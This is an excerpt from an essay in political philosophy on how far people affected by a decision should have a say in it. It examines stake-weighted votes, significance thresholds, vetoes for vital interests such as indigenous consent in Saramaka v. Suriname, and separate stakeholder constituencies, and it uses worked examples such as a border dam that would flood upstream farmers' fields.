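The best reply is that a vote also gives people power over others, whereas the charge of fetishism assumes that votes matter only for what they do for the voter. France's greater influence does nothing for Albert in this example, but he helps to make French decisions that affect many people outside France. If he has more power than Brita over the lives of strangers, an egalitarian can object even though his own life goes no better for it.

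This is a good reason to worry about Albert's French vote, but a poor reason to cut his Australian one, because the strangers gain nothing if he has less say over Australian border rules. They would gain from having votes in France. Futility Closet reports that Goodin and Tanasoca suggest one idealistic way to equalise power, which is to let everyone vote in every election everywhere. They admit that this is "pretty visionary". If everyone abroad whom France affects could vote there, they would share in the power that Albert's French vote gives him over them, and there would be much less reason to discount his vote in Australia.

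Dividing a fixed total would also make Goodin's world electorate less absurd. A foil-buyer with thousands of more important concerns would use almost none of her vote on the dam, while a farmer with little else at stake could use nearly all of hers. But the rule would still fail A, who loses on X only because she has so much else to worry about.

Equal totals may be easier to administer. Angell and Huseby concede that their rule might require data that are difficult and intrusive to collect. If people divide a fixed total themselves, as they do in different ways under storable and quadratic voting, officials need to know less about them. Angell and Huseby set this advantage aside because Goodin and Tanasoca present equal totals as the democratic ideal rather than a practical compromise. Lebrun, in *Should all votes have equal weight?*, also uses the distinction between ideals and practice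 to settle disagreements among supporters of weighted votes, but a government choosing a rule would have to consider both.

### Extra weight for the worse off

In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, the function f gives badly-off people extra votes for a gain or loss of a given size. Angell and Huseby object that such voters may not vote for justice. They imagine a badly-off man with a mistaken view of justice who uses his extra votes to help elect a president who shares it. Her policies make him worse off, so he gets even more votes at the next election and helps re-elect her. Angell and Huseby conclude that nobody can rely on the extra votes to promote justice without knowing how people will use them.

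That conclusion is too demanding. In the earlier square-root example, a poor person had three votes and two rich people had one each. Under equal votes, the rich would always vote the worse option through. Under weighted votes, the better option wins whenever the poor person recognises her own interest, so the weights help even if she does so only half the time. They do harm when the rich would also gain from the better option and the poor person mistakenly votes against it, because she then outvotes them by 3 to 2. Whether extra weight promotes justice depends on how common each kind of case is, and we can form a view on that without predicting every ballot. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also point out that in many theories of justice a person's interests depend partly on her own view of what is good for her, which leaves less room for mistakes.

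Angell and Huseby's other objection is harder to answer. In a democracy, people should settle their disagreements about distributive justice together, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey build one theory of justice into the weights before anybody votes. Even people who accept the theory lose the chance to help choose it. If the rule applied only where everyone already agreed about justice, there would be little left to vote on. The choice of theory can also decide the result, as the choice of f did in the square-root example. Voters can't simply vote on f, because they would need weights for that vote too.

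Every rule has this last problem, including one person, one vote. Angell and Huseby need a standard for how important an interest is and another for when it is too offensive to count, and people disagree about both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that if we define stakes without any theory of justice, the weights will sometimes work against justice, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that. So Angell and Huseby can claim only that their weights depend on fewer disputed judgments, not that they are neutral.

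### Do equally well-off people have equal stakes?

Angell and Huseby also object that the rule mismeasures stakes. They take a person's stake to be the gap between how well off she is and how well off she ought to be. They infer that if A and B are equally well off, they have equal stakes in a decision that affects A hugely and B barely at all. The formula doesn't have this implication, which would be a fatal defect in any rule of proportion.

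Let f be the square root, and let A and B both start at 100. A proposal would reduce A to 25 and B to 99. Their weights are

A: |√100 − √25| = 5

B: |√100 − √99| ≈ 0.05

A therefore has about a hundred times as many votes as B. The formula compares each person's situation under one option with her own under the other, so people who start equally well off can have very different stakes. Angell and Huseby quote Brighouse and Fleurbaey as saying that stakes measure "the impact of decisions on individual advantage".

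They also give an example in which A is as well off as she ought to be and B is slightly worse off. The decision again affects A far more, yet they think the rule would give B the larger stake. Suppose B would fall from 81 to 80, while A would again fall from 100 to 25. B's weight is about 0.06, compared with A's 5. No choice of f could give B the larger weight, because the range of A's fall includes the whole range of B's. B could have the larger stake if the decision offered A a big gain above 100 and f were almost flat in that range.

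Angell and Huseby can still make a narrower complaint, that Brighouse and Fleurbaey give different weights to changes of the same size. In the square-root example, the poor person got more votes than each rich person, although each rich person had more at stake in the ordinary sense. But if Angell and Huseby press this complaint, they will have trouble with part of their own answer to the worry about wealth.

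### Would the rich gain votes?

If votes follow stakes, people who own more may get more votes, since land, houses and shares give their owners an interest in many decisions. Goodin and Tanasoca think this conflicts with democratic equality, and their equal totals would prevent it. Angell and Huseby agree that the rich should not dominate politics, but don't think their own rule would allow it.

They point out that property is only one source of interests. The owner of a planned factory may stand to gain a great deal, while many other people may have interests in the wildlife on the site, in walking there, or in cheap housing. This is true, but it does little to protect a few families living on the land when a mine has thousands of investors.

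A better reply is that the amount of money at stake does not measure the strength of an interest. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing a given percentage is equally bad for everyone. A billionaire who loses 10 million loses 1 per cent of her fortune, while a family with 20,000 that loses 5,000 loses a quarter of its wealth. The family's stake is then nearly thirty times the billionaire's, although she loses 2,000 times as much money. This calculation only takes into account that a given sum matters less to the rich, and it gives the poor no special priority.

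Angell and Huseby go further and argue that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. If we could increase either of two people's autonomy by the same amount, we should choose the one who has barely any. So a small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life may outweigh a billionaire with a large investment in it. That seems right, but it means giving different weights to changes of the same size, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do with well-being. Angell and Huseby leave open which principle should govern the distribution of autonomy, and insist that it would not be a principle of distributive justice. But people would still disagree about that principle, and nobody would have voted on it. Giving extra weight to people with little autonomy also fits badly with Angell and Huseby's claim that only the degree of effect should count.

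Without that argument, the logarithm still limits the influence a billionaire gets from one large investment, but not what she gains by having many investments. Someone with houses in ten towns would have some say in all ten, and Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people will end up with more total influence than some poor people. They reply that the same may be true of anyone with many or strong interests. A tenant in one of those towns would still have more say than the owner on any question that mattered more to the tenant. Angell and Huseby disagree with Goodin and Tanasoca mainly about whether the owner's larger total is still unfair.

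### Weighing other people's stakes before voting

Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers leaving the votes equal and asking voters to do the weighting themselves. Each citizen would have two roles. As a claim-maker, she says what the decision should be, based partly on how it would affect her. As an adjudicator, she weighs each person's claim in proportion to how far the decision affects that person. She then casts one ordinary vote.

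In the table above, B has a small claim against proposal X. As an adjudicator she finds 10 units in favour and 4 against, so she votes for it. A and C do the same, and X passes unanimously. If everyone judges well and votes accordingly, the result is the same as under weighted votes, and no official has to assign weights. But voters have to find out how much is at stake for one another, which is difficult in a large electorate. They also have to be willing to act on what they find, and in a secret ballot B could vote for her own interest without anyone knowing.

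This approach could help foreigners who have no vote, because a person can make a claim without casting a ballot. Suppose the country building the border dam has a million voters who would each gain one unit from it, and a thousand farmers upstream would each lose 10,000. An adjudicator who counts claims from abroad finds ten million units against the dam and one million for it. If every citizen votes on that basis, they reject the dam, though no farmer votes. If the citizens instead voted in their own interest, giving each farmer one vote would not stop the dam.

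However, the farmers would depend entirely on the citizens' consciences. If 40 per cent of the citizens weigh the farmers' claims and vote against the dam, while 60 per cent vote for their own electricity, the dam goes ahead by 600,000 votes to 400,000. With votes weighted by stakes, the farmers would defeat it by ten million to one million even if every citizen voted selfishly. To win over 40 per cent of the citizens, the farmers would have to make themselves heard in a country whose politicians lose no votes by ignoring them.

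## Thresholds and vetoes for vital interests

Votes weighted by stake would protect the farmers upstream against a million selfish voters, but not against an unlimited number of them. Suppose a decision would take 100 units of well-being from each of one million people and give 0.02 units to each of eight billion others, a gain that hardly any of them would notice. The million would cast 100 million votes against the decision and the eight billion would cast 160 million in favour, so it would pass.

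By the standard of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem this is the right result, since the gains exceed the losses by 60 million units. Anyone who thinks the million should win therefore has to reject the sum as the standard. Giving priority to the worse off can help the million, but however much priority f gives, enough small gains will outweigh a large loss. Suppose everyone starts at 100, the million lose everything, and f is the square root. Each of the million has a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.001, so the million win by 10 million votes to 8 million. But if the small gain rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the others have about 12 million votes and win again.

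A significance threshold avoids this by giving no say to people whose stakes are too small. A veto leaves everyone's votes unchanged but lets the people with the most to lose block the decision.

### Where to draw the line

Some versions of the all-affected principle include a threshold. *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* states it as a rule that "all and only" those whom a decision significantly affects should have a say. Who gets a say then depends on what counts as a significant effect.

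The British political theorist David Held counts people as significantly affected when a decision has an impact on their capacity to fulfil their vital needs. His *Principles of Cosmopolitan Order* (2005) starts from the view that individuals, rather than states, are the ultimate units of moral concern. In a 2004 book, he sorted effects into three grades. Strong effects reach needs such as health and housing and can shorten people's lives. Moderate effects limit people's ability to take part in the economic, cultural and political life of their community. Weak effects change only their lifestyles or what they can buy. The dam has a strong effect on the farmers, and cheaper foil has a weak effect on the stranger who buys it.

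People above Held's line should have an equal opportunity to influence the decision, directly or through elected representatives. This excludes the eight billion, but the problem with equal votes returns among those who remain. Suppose the threshold is 10 units, one million people have 100 units each at stake, and two million on the other side have 11 each. With equal votes the two million win, though their stakes total only 22 million units against the minority's 100 million. A threshold therefore needs some rule of proportion for the people above it, unless their stakes are roughly equal.

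Gould's *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* applies the principle only to outsiders. She argues that members of a state, a firm or an association should have equal rights to run it because they pursue shared goals, regardless of how much each decision affects each member. Outsiders have a claim when a decision could seriously affect their chances of fulfilling their basic human rights. By basic rights she means those that people need for any human activity at all, as opposed to those they need to flourish further.

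Gould would give these outsiders "democratic input", which can take several forms. Sometimes decision-makers need only consider the effects on outsiders. Usually they must hear from the outsiders themselves, for example in a public forum, because imagining other people's needs is not enough. In the most serious cases outsiders should have full rights to participate, in proportion to how much the decision affects them or even on equal terms with members. Gould thinks outsiders need full participation or representation in some cases where the decision would affect them more than the people making it. The farmers' case seems to be one of these, because they would lose their livelihoods while the citizens gained some electricity.

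She has two reasons for not applying the principle to everyone. Unequal rights would undermine the equality of members, and whoever decided in advance who was affected could use that power to reproduce existing inequalities. The second worry also applies to outsiders, because someone still has to decide which foreigners pass the test. But a test of basic rights requires much less information than a full set of weights. An official has to find out whether the farmers would lose their livelihoods, but not whether the loss is 9,000 units or 10,000.

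Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, sets the threshold at essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Self-development means acquiring the capabilities a person needs to realise her potential, and self-determination means governing her own life and sharing in decisions on matters she can't settle alone. Food, shelter, education and security matter a great deal for both, while getting a seat for a new film does not. Above the threshold, the claim to a say grows with the effect on these interests, so Warren's view combines a threshold with proportionality.

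Warren nevertheless rejects unequal votes. He finds the logic of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal compelling, but thinks democratic publics would see it as creating classes of citizen. He also fears for the welfare state, because taxpayers who support schools and hospitals that other people use more than they do might stop if those people also got more votes.

Warren's alternative is to keep rights equal and let people use them unequally. Every Canadian has the same entitlement to medical care, but the sick receive more of it. In the same way, everyone may speak, organise, protest, sue or support an advocacy group, and people tend to do these things when something important to them is at risk. Some of these powers work across borders. His main example is the American civil rights movement. Elected politicians failed to secure the rights of black Americans for almost a century after Reconstruction,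 and activists eventually won them by organising and going to court.

The example shows that such powers can succeed where voting has failed, but that they can be slow even for citizens who could sue in their own country's courts. The farmers would first have to find a court or parliamentary committee in the building country willing to hear them. Warren himself accepts that unequal circumstances make it harder for some people to use equal rights. Shapiro (2017) makes a similar point against institutions designed to encourage deliberation in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, arguing that people with intense preferences and plenty of resources easily hijack them and use their leverage to bargain for what they want. A power company with a legal department may be heard more often than a thousand farmers with much more to lose. Warren's system would match influence to stakes well only if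 the people with high stakes also had the means to use it.

### The cliff, and harms too small to count

Any threshold treats very similar people differently. If the line is at 10 units, someone with 10.1 at stake has a say and her neighbour with 9.9 has none. Under pure proportionality, the weight of their votes would differ by only about 2 per cent. The neighbour has good reason to complain, and both have good reason to exaggerate their stakes when officials assess them.

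Officials could remove the cliff without letting the tiny stakes back in by subtracting 10 from each person's stake and giving votes only for what is left. The person with 10.1 would then get 0.1 votes, her neighbour none, and someone with 100 would get 90. Officials could instead square the stakes, which requires no threshold. In the opening example, the million would have 10,000 votes each, or 10 billion altogether, and the eight billion would have 3.2 million between them. Neither rule guarantees that the option with the largest total well-being wins, but someone who wants the million to win has already given up that guarantee.

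These adjustments don't help people who suffer many small harms. Suppose the building country issues permits to divert water from another river, and a farmer downstream loses 1 unit from each diversion. With a threshold of 10, she has no say over any of them. After a hundred diversions she has lost 100 units, as much as the worst-off people in the opening example. Officials could apply the threshold to the whole programme of diversions instead of to each permit, but then they have to decide which permits belong to the same programme. A government that wants to avoid consulting anyone will prefer to treat them as separate.

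Small risks raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a policy gives each of eight billion people one additional chance in a million of dying. Life is a vital interest on every account, but hardly anyone would call a one-in-a-million risk a significant effect on it. If the threshold excludes risks of that size, nobody has a say, although we should expect the policy to kill about 8,000 people. Gould's test covers people whom a decision may "prospectively" affect, so it includes risks in principle, but it doesn't specify how large they must be. Proportional weights at least count all 8,000 expected deaths. Thresholds face this problem with any policy that imposes a small risk on very many people, including some decisions about AI.

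A threshold keeps people with trivial benefits at stake from outvoting people who face ruin, but it also stops small harms from counting even when they add up to something terrible. We should probably distinguish between kinds of interest as well as sizes of effect. Slightly cheaper purchases don't add up to a vital interest, even across eight billion people, but a tiny risk of death to each of those people means that some of them will die.

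### Rights to delay, appeal or block

When only one person has a stake, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle already effectively gives her a veto. A veto for vital interests goes further, because it applies even when many others have stakes too. In the opening example, the million could stop the measure no matter how much the eight billion stood to gain.

In his earlier work on democracy and domination, Ian Shapiro proposed a more graduated version, in which people whose basic interests are at risk have stronger rights in the decision than others. They would first have a right to delay it, then to appeal against it, and in the most serious cases to block it. If the farmers had a right to delay, the building country would have to stop and negotiate before starting construction. An appeal would take the plan to a body that could send it back. Only a right to block would let the farmers stop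 the dam on their own authority.

Belgium's "alarm bell" procedure resembles the mildest of these rights. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) explains that the Dutch-speaking or French-speaking group in the federal House of Representatives can use it if the group thinks a bill will harm its vital interests. The bill then stops for 30 days while the council of ministers looks for a solution. The two language groups have equal numbers in the council, which decides unanimously, so any solution has to satisfy both. If the ministers fail, the government will almost certainly have to resign. The groups have rarely used the procedure, probably in part because it threatens the government and perhaps also because it only delays a bill.

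In Northern Ireland, politicians used a stronger mechanism far more often. Thirty members of the Assembly could sign a "petition of concern", which could make a vote require support from both unionists and nationalists. Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Some dealt with matters that plainly divided the two communities, including nine on the Irish language and four on flags, but 19 were on welfare reform, five on same-sex marriage and two on abortion. The Democratic Unionist Party tabled the abortion petitions. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* argues that opposing abortion can't be a vital interest of unionism, partly because the party's former leader has said that Irish nationalists wrote to tell her they would vote for the party on that issue.

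One remedy is to list in advance the subjects on which a group may use its veto. However, each group would want the longest possible list, and a constitution is hard to amend when interests change. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* prefers to make groups justify each veto in terms that others could reasonably accept, with human rights law as a possible standard. A group's own view of its vital interests would then no longer be decisive. Northern Ireland's parties took a step in this direction in 2020, when they agreed that every petition should state its grounds and trigger 14 days of consideration. No one tabled a petition in the next two years. But the Democratic Unionist Party still had another veto, because it could bring down the executive. It did so in February 2022 over trading arrangements after Brexit, and the Assembly stopped working.

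These disputes concern groups that govern together, and the farmers have much less power than such groups. They can't bring down the government of the country doing the building, and losing their fields would meet almost any test of a vital interest. Although the Northern Irish experience gives a reason to make the farmers explain a veto, it hardly justifies denying them one.

### When both sides have vital interests

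A veto also changes what people can get by bargaining. Suppose the dam would cost the farmers 10 million units and bring the building country benefits worth 20 million, and suppose money could make up for both. With a veto, the farmers can demand full compensation and a share of the benefits before they agree, which is better for them than claiming damages afterwards. But if each of the thousand farmers has her own veto, the last to sign can demand almost the whole surplus. A single group veto, exercised by majority vote, avoids this but lets 501 farmers sell the land of the other 499.

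Bargaining doesn't help when neither side can give way without losing something vital. Suppose the dam is meant to supply drinking water to a city of 200,000 people, where contaminated wells kill 40 people a year. The reservoir would destroy the thousand farmers' only livelihood. Life and subsistence are both vital interests, so both groups qualify for a veto.

If each group can veto any outcome that harms its vital interests, the farmers rule out building the dam and the city rules out leaving things as they are, so no option is permissible. If groups can veto only changes, the farmers block the dam and 40 people keep dying every year. But if the dam already exists and the proposal is to remove it so that the farmers' families can return to their land, the city can veto the removal, and the dam stays. The interests are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on which arrangement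 came first.

The main weakness of absolute vetoes is that they protect people from new harms but do nothing for those whom the present arrangement already harms. Held has a related worry that requiring everyone's consent would let minorities block public responses to important problems, so he prefers majority decisions within limits that protect each person's basic standing. He would also give priority to the most urgent needs, especially where the consequences are immediate and a matter of life and death. In this case that favours the city, unless the farmers would starve without their land. Held admits that this priority does not settle every such clash.

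Someone therefore has to compare the two vital interests, most obviously by how many people each option would harm and how badly, which is what proportional weights were meant to do. A right to delay is more useful here than a right to block, because it gives people time to look for a third option. The city might pay for a water treatment plant, or the building country might find the farmers land of equal quality before it floods theirs. But on the figures above, 40 people die during each year of negotiation, so a right to delay needs a time limit when both sides have this much to lose.

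### The consent of indigenous peoples

International rules on indigenous land are the best-known attempt to give people a veto of this kind. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007, requires a state to consult an indigenous people in good faith, through their own representative institutions, before it approves a project that affects their land. The consultation must aim to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody coerced or manipulated them into giving it, prior if the state asked before it approved the project, and informed if they understood what the project would do.

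Whether this amounts to a veto depends on the project. A state must not move indigenous people from their land, or store hazardous materials on it, without their consent. For most other projects, the Declaration requires the state to seek consent but does not say what should happen if the people refuse. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration gives them no general power of veto. But he thought a significant and direct impact on their lives or territories creates a strong presumption that a project should not go ahead without their consent, and that in some cases this presumption becomes a prohibition. The right therefore gets stronger as the impact on the people grows, rather like Shapiro's.

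The Saramaka people of Suriname, descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled along the Suriname River, had good reason to want such a right. In the 1960s, a dam that powered an aluminium smelter flooded a large part of their territory and displaced thousands of them. Around the turn of the century, the government issued logging and mining concessions on their remaining land without properly consulting them. The Saramaka took their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applied the rules for indigenous peoples to them as a tribal people.

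In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the court ruled that Suriname could issue logging and mining concessions in Saramaka territory if it consulted the Saramaka, gave them a reasonable share of the benefits, arranged an independent assessment of the environmental and social effects, and did not endanger their survival as a people. Suriname also needed their consent, but only for large projects that would have a major impact on their territory.

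The court's rule on consent includes a threshold above which people can refuse and below which they are only consulted. This difference is smaller than the one between having a vote and having none, because people below the threshold still have a say. But a government that fears a refusal still has a reason to license one large mine as several small ones.

The court also ordered Suriname to mark out the Saramaka's territory and give them collective legal title to it. More than ten years later, Suriname had not done so. The judgment established a right to refuse the largest projects, but the Saramaka still depended on the government that had issued the concessions to carry out the judgment.

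## Separate constituencies for separate issues

Weights, thresholds and vetoes give outsiders some influence over a decision that an existing government still makes. Some theorists would instead create a separate demos for each issue, or for each organisation powerful enough to shape people's lives. The farmers upstream would share a river constituency with the people who use the river's water and electricity, whatever their nationality. A farmer might also belong to one constituency for a mining company and another for an aid agency, while still voting in her own country.

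Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, argues that people belong to many constituencies, each united by a shared essential interest. Some of these constituencies are latent, meaning that nobody organises them or speaks for them. On this view, the farmers are already a constituency, and democrats should try to get them a representative.

### Macdonald's stakeholder democracy

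The political theorist Terry Macdonald worked out the proposal in detail in her book *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008). She starts with power, whereas democratic theory usually starts with a closed society with one government and one body of citizens. *We the stakeholders* (Brandi 2009), a review of the book, reports that Macdonald calls power "public" when it constrains the autonomy of a group of people in problematic ways. Everyone whose autonomy an organisation constrains in this way belongs to its stakeholder community, and that community should control how the organisation uses its power.

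A charity or a company can therefore hold public power even though it makes no laws. Suppose an aid agency is the only source of clean water in a district and decides which villages get wells. The villagers are its stakeholders, because they must arrange their lives around its decisions. Macdonald's definition also works as a threshold. The foil-buyer is not a stakeholder in the dam, because a fraction of a cent leaves her as free as before. *Citizens or stakeholders?* (Macdonald 2012), a later summary of her view, refers to people whose autonomy a decision "prospectively" constrains, which would include the farmers before the water rises.

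Macdonald's definition depends heavily on the word "problematic". Traffic laws constrain drivers, but few people would call that a problem. People who disagree about whether a constraint is problematic also disagree about who belongs to the constituency, and the definition leaves open who should settle the matter.

Brandi points out that sometimes no organisation holds the power. When countries cut taxes to attract investment from one another, each loses some freedom to set its own tax policy, although nobody decided that it should, so the people affected have no one to hold to account. Warren answers that they should create a body that can act on the problem, and he counts the Paris climate agreement as such a step.

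### Representation without elections

Macdonald doesn't think stakeholders need elections to control their representatives. An election authorises someone to act for the voters and lets them remove her later. Macdonald looks for other ways to do both, and divides each task into two parts.

Suppose an organisation represents the farmers in talks with the power company. To authorise it, the farmers have to delegate certain tasks. They might let it negotiate the height of the reservoir but not sell their land. Someone must also empower it with money, staff and access to the talks. To hold it to account, the farmers must be able to see what it has agreed to (transparency) and to take away its resources or role if they are dissatisfied (disempowerment).

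Macdonald applies this scheme mainly to non-governmental organisations (NGOs). A donor would identify an NGO's stakeholders, ask them for a mandate and make its grant conditional on what they said. She admits this would be a heavy burden if each donor did it separately, and suggests joint arrangements for a whole sector or region.

Brandi doubts that donors would have much reason to follow the stakeholders' instructions. A company in a rich country may have little in common with an indigenous people whose representatives it funds, and it loses little by ignoring that people's instructions. NGOs also lose money for reasons unrelated to their performance, and some had to close in the financial crisis while Brandi was writing. Equal votes at least give rich and poor the same formal power, but under Macdonald's scheme richer and better-educated people would find it easier to make their instructions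 heard.

The stakeholders' representatives are supposed to decide by deliberating. If they cannot agree, Macdonald would have representatives of states vote on the question. Brandi concludes that a significant part of the model "collapses into indirect democracy" through states. This would probably happen in the hardest cases. The farmers want to keep their fields and the power company wants to flood them, so their dispute could easily end up with governments. The farmers would then depend on their own government's willingness to fight for them.

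Macdonald nevertheless thinks this is a better way to democratise global politics than building a world state. Many separate organisations already hold power across borders, and each could answer to its own stakeholders without anyone first bringing them under a single government. *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’*, a later article by Macdonald, adds an argument about competence. A demos needs institutions that can carry out its decisions, such as bureaucracies and information systems. Macdonald argues that no global electorate could know enough to design all of these from scratch, so new constituencies should try to take control of existing institutions built for other purposes. The river constituency, for example, would do better to seek control of the agency that operates the dam than to found a parliament, which would have no engineers to carry out its decisions.

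This is a good reason not to design a world state all at once. It's a weaker objection to a state that grows gradually out of existing institutions, which is closer to how Goodin thinks democracy develops.

### Firms, agencies and associations

*The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) applies the all-affected principle to organisations instead of single decisions. People should be able to influence an organisation if, and only if, its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. These organisations include government agencies, companies, civic associations and foreign states. Organisations usually have procedures for making decisions, so people who want to be included know whom to approach and which rules to change.

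Fung also disagrees with Goodin about people who are only possibly affected. Suppose two neighbouring towns, A and B, do each other no harm. Fung sees no reason to merge their electorates merely because A could build a power plant that poisons B. If A starts making decisions of that kind, B's residents gain a claim to influence those decisions. Membership would change as the effects change, so nobody would have to draw a permanent boundary wide enough for every possibility.

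This works well for a power plant that will pollute for thirty years, because B's residents can gain influence while most of the harm is still avoidable. But a dam floods the fields once, so the farmers need a say while the government is still considering where to build. At that point they are only possibly affected. Fung's approach can include them if a serious plan is enough to give them a claim, but it then needs a standard for how serious the plan must be.

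Whelan objects that every decision would need a different constituency. Fung replies "Guilty as charged", and argues that people already manage several memberships, in unions, school councils and local authorities as well as states. They also don't have to take part actively in every organisation that affects them. Workers can influence wages by bargaining with their employer or by voting for politicians who will raise the minimum wage. Fung adds two passive forms of influence: generous welfare benefits put pressure on employers because workers can afford to leave, and strong social norms may make employers treat them well.

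Counting passive influence makes the principle easier, perhaps too easy, to satisfy. Fung would count it as satisfied if each person had at least one of these forms of influence over every organisation that regularly or deeply affects her. A farmer could then count as having influence over the dam merely because officials in the building country are reluctant to flood people's homes. Their reluctance would help her, but she could do nothing if they changed their minds. Fung himself says that any institutions based on the principle must leave substantial room for active influence.

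### Who speaks for a constituency?

Warren thinks many existing institutions already apply the principle in part. School districts, irrigation districts and transport authorities each deal with one set of problems. Vancouver Coastal Health, a Canadian health authority, sets up groups of patients, such as people with complicated diabetes, to help define its work. The International Joint Commission deals with the waters along the Canada-United States border.

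However, these bodies give the people they affect very different amounts of power. A patient group may be able to advise a health authority but not overrule it. Canada and the United States each appoint three of the International Joint Commission's six commissioners, and the people who live around the Great Lakes don't elect any of them.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria comes closer to Macdonald's idea. It pays for prevention and treatment, mostly in poorer countries. Its board has twenty voting seats in two blocs.

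| Donor bloc | Seats | Implementer bloc | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8 | Governments of developing countries, by region | 7 |
| Private foundations | 1 | NGOs from developing countries | 1 |
| Companies | 1 | NGOs from developed countries | 1 |
| | | Communities living with the diseases | 1 |

Each constituency chooses its own board member. The board tries to reach consensus, and when it can't, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each bloc. If everyone attends, that means seven of the ten votes in each bloc. The NGOs and the communities have three seats between them, so they can block a motion only if at least one government in their bloc joins them. The people whose lives depend most directly on the Fund hold one of the twenty seats, which is more than they would have on a board of governments alone but far less than their share of what is at stake.

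A seat reserved for a constituency may still go to someone who answers mainly to others. Fung describes a study in which Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeijken asked leaders of international NGOs to whom they should be accountable and to whom they actually were. The leaders said they should be accountable to the people their programmes were meant to help, among others, but in practice hardly answered to them at all and answered mainly to donors and board members.

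Labour standards raise a similar problem. Koenig-Archibugi and Kate Macdonald's *Accountability-by-Proxy in Transnational Non-State Governance* (2013) finds that in most private schemes to protect workers' rights, consumers and activists hold the managers to account on behalf of workers in poorer countries. They also report that in some cases the workers and communities meant to benefit did not appear to welcome the results. A shopper in London may want a factory that breaks the rules to close, while its workers may want it to improve and stay open.

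Elections would make it easier to tell whether workers support the people speaking for them. But Reinecke and Donaghey (2021) note in *Transnational Representation in Global Labour Governance and the Politics of Input Legitimacy* that private rule-making rarely rests on a vote by the people in whose name the rules are made. Warren has another remedy, meant to keep well-organised groups and permanent lobbyists from dominating consultations. Officials can choose participants from the affected population by near-random selection or by sampling each part of it separately. The farmers would then be heard even if they had no organisation. But random selection requires a list of the people affected, and those chosen have to answer to the rest only if the rules provide for it.

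### Which issue is it?

Before anyone can form a constituency, someone has to decide what the issue is. If the dam is treated as a question about energy, everyone who buys electricity is included. If it is treated as a question about land, mainly the farmers are. It could also be treated as a question about fish or the climate. Each definition brings in different people and may produce a different result, so the power to define an issue can matter as much as the power to decide it. Fung accepts that conflicts over who should have influence are inevitable, and says that settling them requires both principles and institutions.

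Issues also affect one another. Suppose three villages share a river, and a canal, a reservoir and a factory would each take water from it. A separate constituency decides on each project, and all three villages belong to every constituency. The river has enough water for any two projects but would run dry with all three. Each village prefers a different pair and votes for the projects in that pair, so every project is approved by two votes to one and the river runs dry.

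| | Canal | Reservoir | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| North village | Yes | Yes | No |
| Middle village | Yes | No | Yes |
| South village | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

All three projects pass and the river runs dry, although no village voted for that combination. Suppose each village gets 10 units of well-being from its favourite pair of projects, 4 from either other pair, 3 from any single project and nothing if no project goes ahead, but loses 20 if the river runs dry. Every village would then have been better off if all three votes had gone the other way. Social choice theorists call this kind of result a paradox of multiple elections.

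In the pub example, equal votes also produced a combination that suited nobody, but weighting the votes by stakes solved the problem. Weighting the votes on each project separately can't solve it here, because a village's stake in one project depends on what happens to the others. If the reservoir is built without the factory, adding the canal raises the North village's well-being from 3 to 10. If the reservoir and the factory are both built, adding the canal lowers it from 4 to minus 20. An official setting weights for the canal vote would need to know the results of the other two votes.

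A village that foresaw the other results could change its vote and save the river, but each would rather another village gave way. They could settle this easily if they voted on combinations of projects, since any pair gives them 18 units in total. But that requires one body with authority over all three projects. A river authority that controls canals, reservoirs and factories is already rather like a government, and its decisions about electricity will affect people beyond the river. Brandi similarly argues that environmental problems, which many NGOs work on at once, need central coordination. States have the same difficulty with their separate ministries, but a cabinet can overrule them. A system of separate constituencies would need a similar body, although that body wouldn't need to control everything.

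### Weights inside a constituency

A constituency gives each person a lasting membership, so it requires much less information than proportional voting. Officials need to know who lives on the river, but not how much each resident gains or loses from every decision. Lasting membership also gives people time to organise and learn how the dam works. But it treats people with very different stakes alike unless votes within the constituency are also weighted.

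The thousand farmers would gain almost nothing from the river constituency if they and the million citizens who want the dam's electricity had one vote each. Macdonald avoids this by having representatives deliberate instead, but only until they fail to agree. Fung says a natural reading of his principle would give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, so he allows some members of a constituency to have more weight than others.

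Reserving blocs of votes for different groups is a crude way to provide separate constituencies. Members of the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certifying timber, belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the total vote. Within each chamber, members from richer countries have half the votes and members from poorer countries have the other half. If a chamber had 90 members from richer countries and 30 from poorer ones, each of the 30 would have three times the weight of each of the 90. But people who live in a certified forest have a vote only if they, or an organisation that represents them, join the Council.

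The river constituency could likewise give half its votes to the farmers and half to the citizens. Each farmer's vote would then weigh a thousand times as much as a citizen's. This is much better than one vote each, though by the earlier figures a farmer has 10,000 times as much at stake. Requiring a majority in both blocs would give each side a veto, which would favour existing arrangements, as vetoes usually do.

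Fixed shares of the vote can't be right for every decision the constituency makes. If the farmers always have half the votes, they have too much say over how often to service the turbines, which hardly concerns them, and too little over whether to flood more of their fields.

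## Equal votes for those subject to the law

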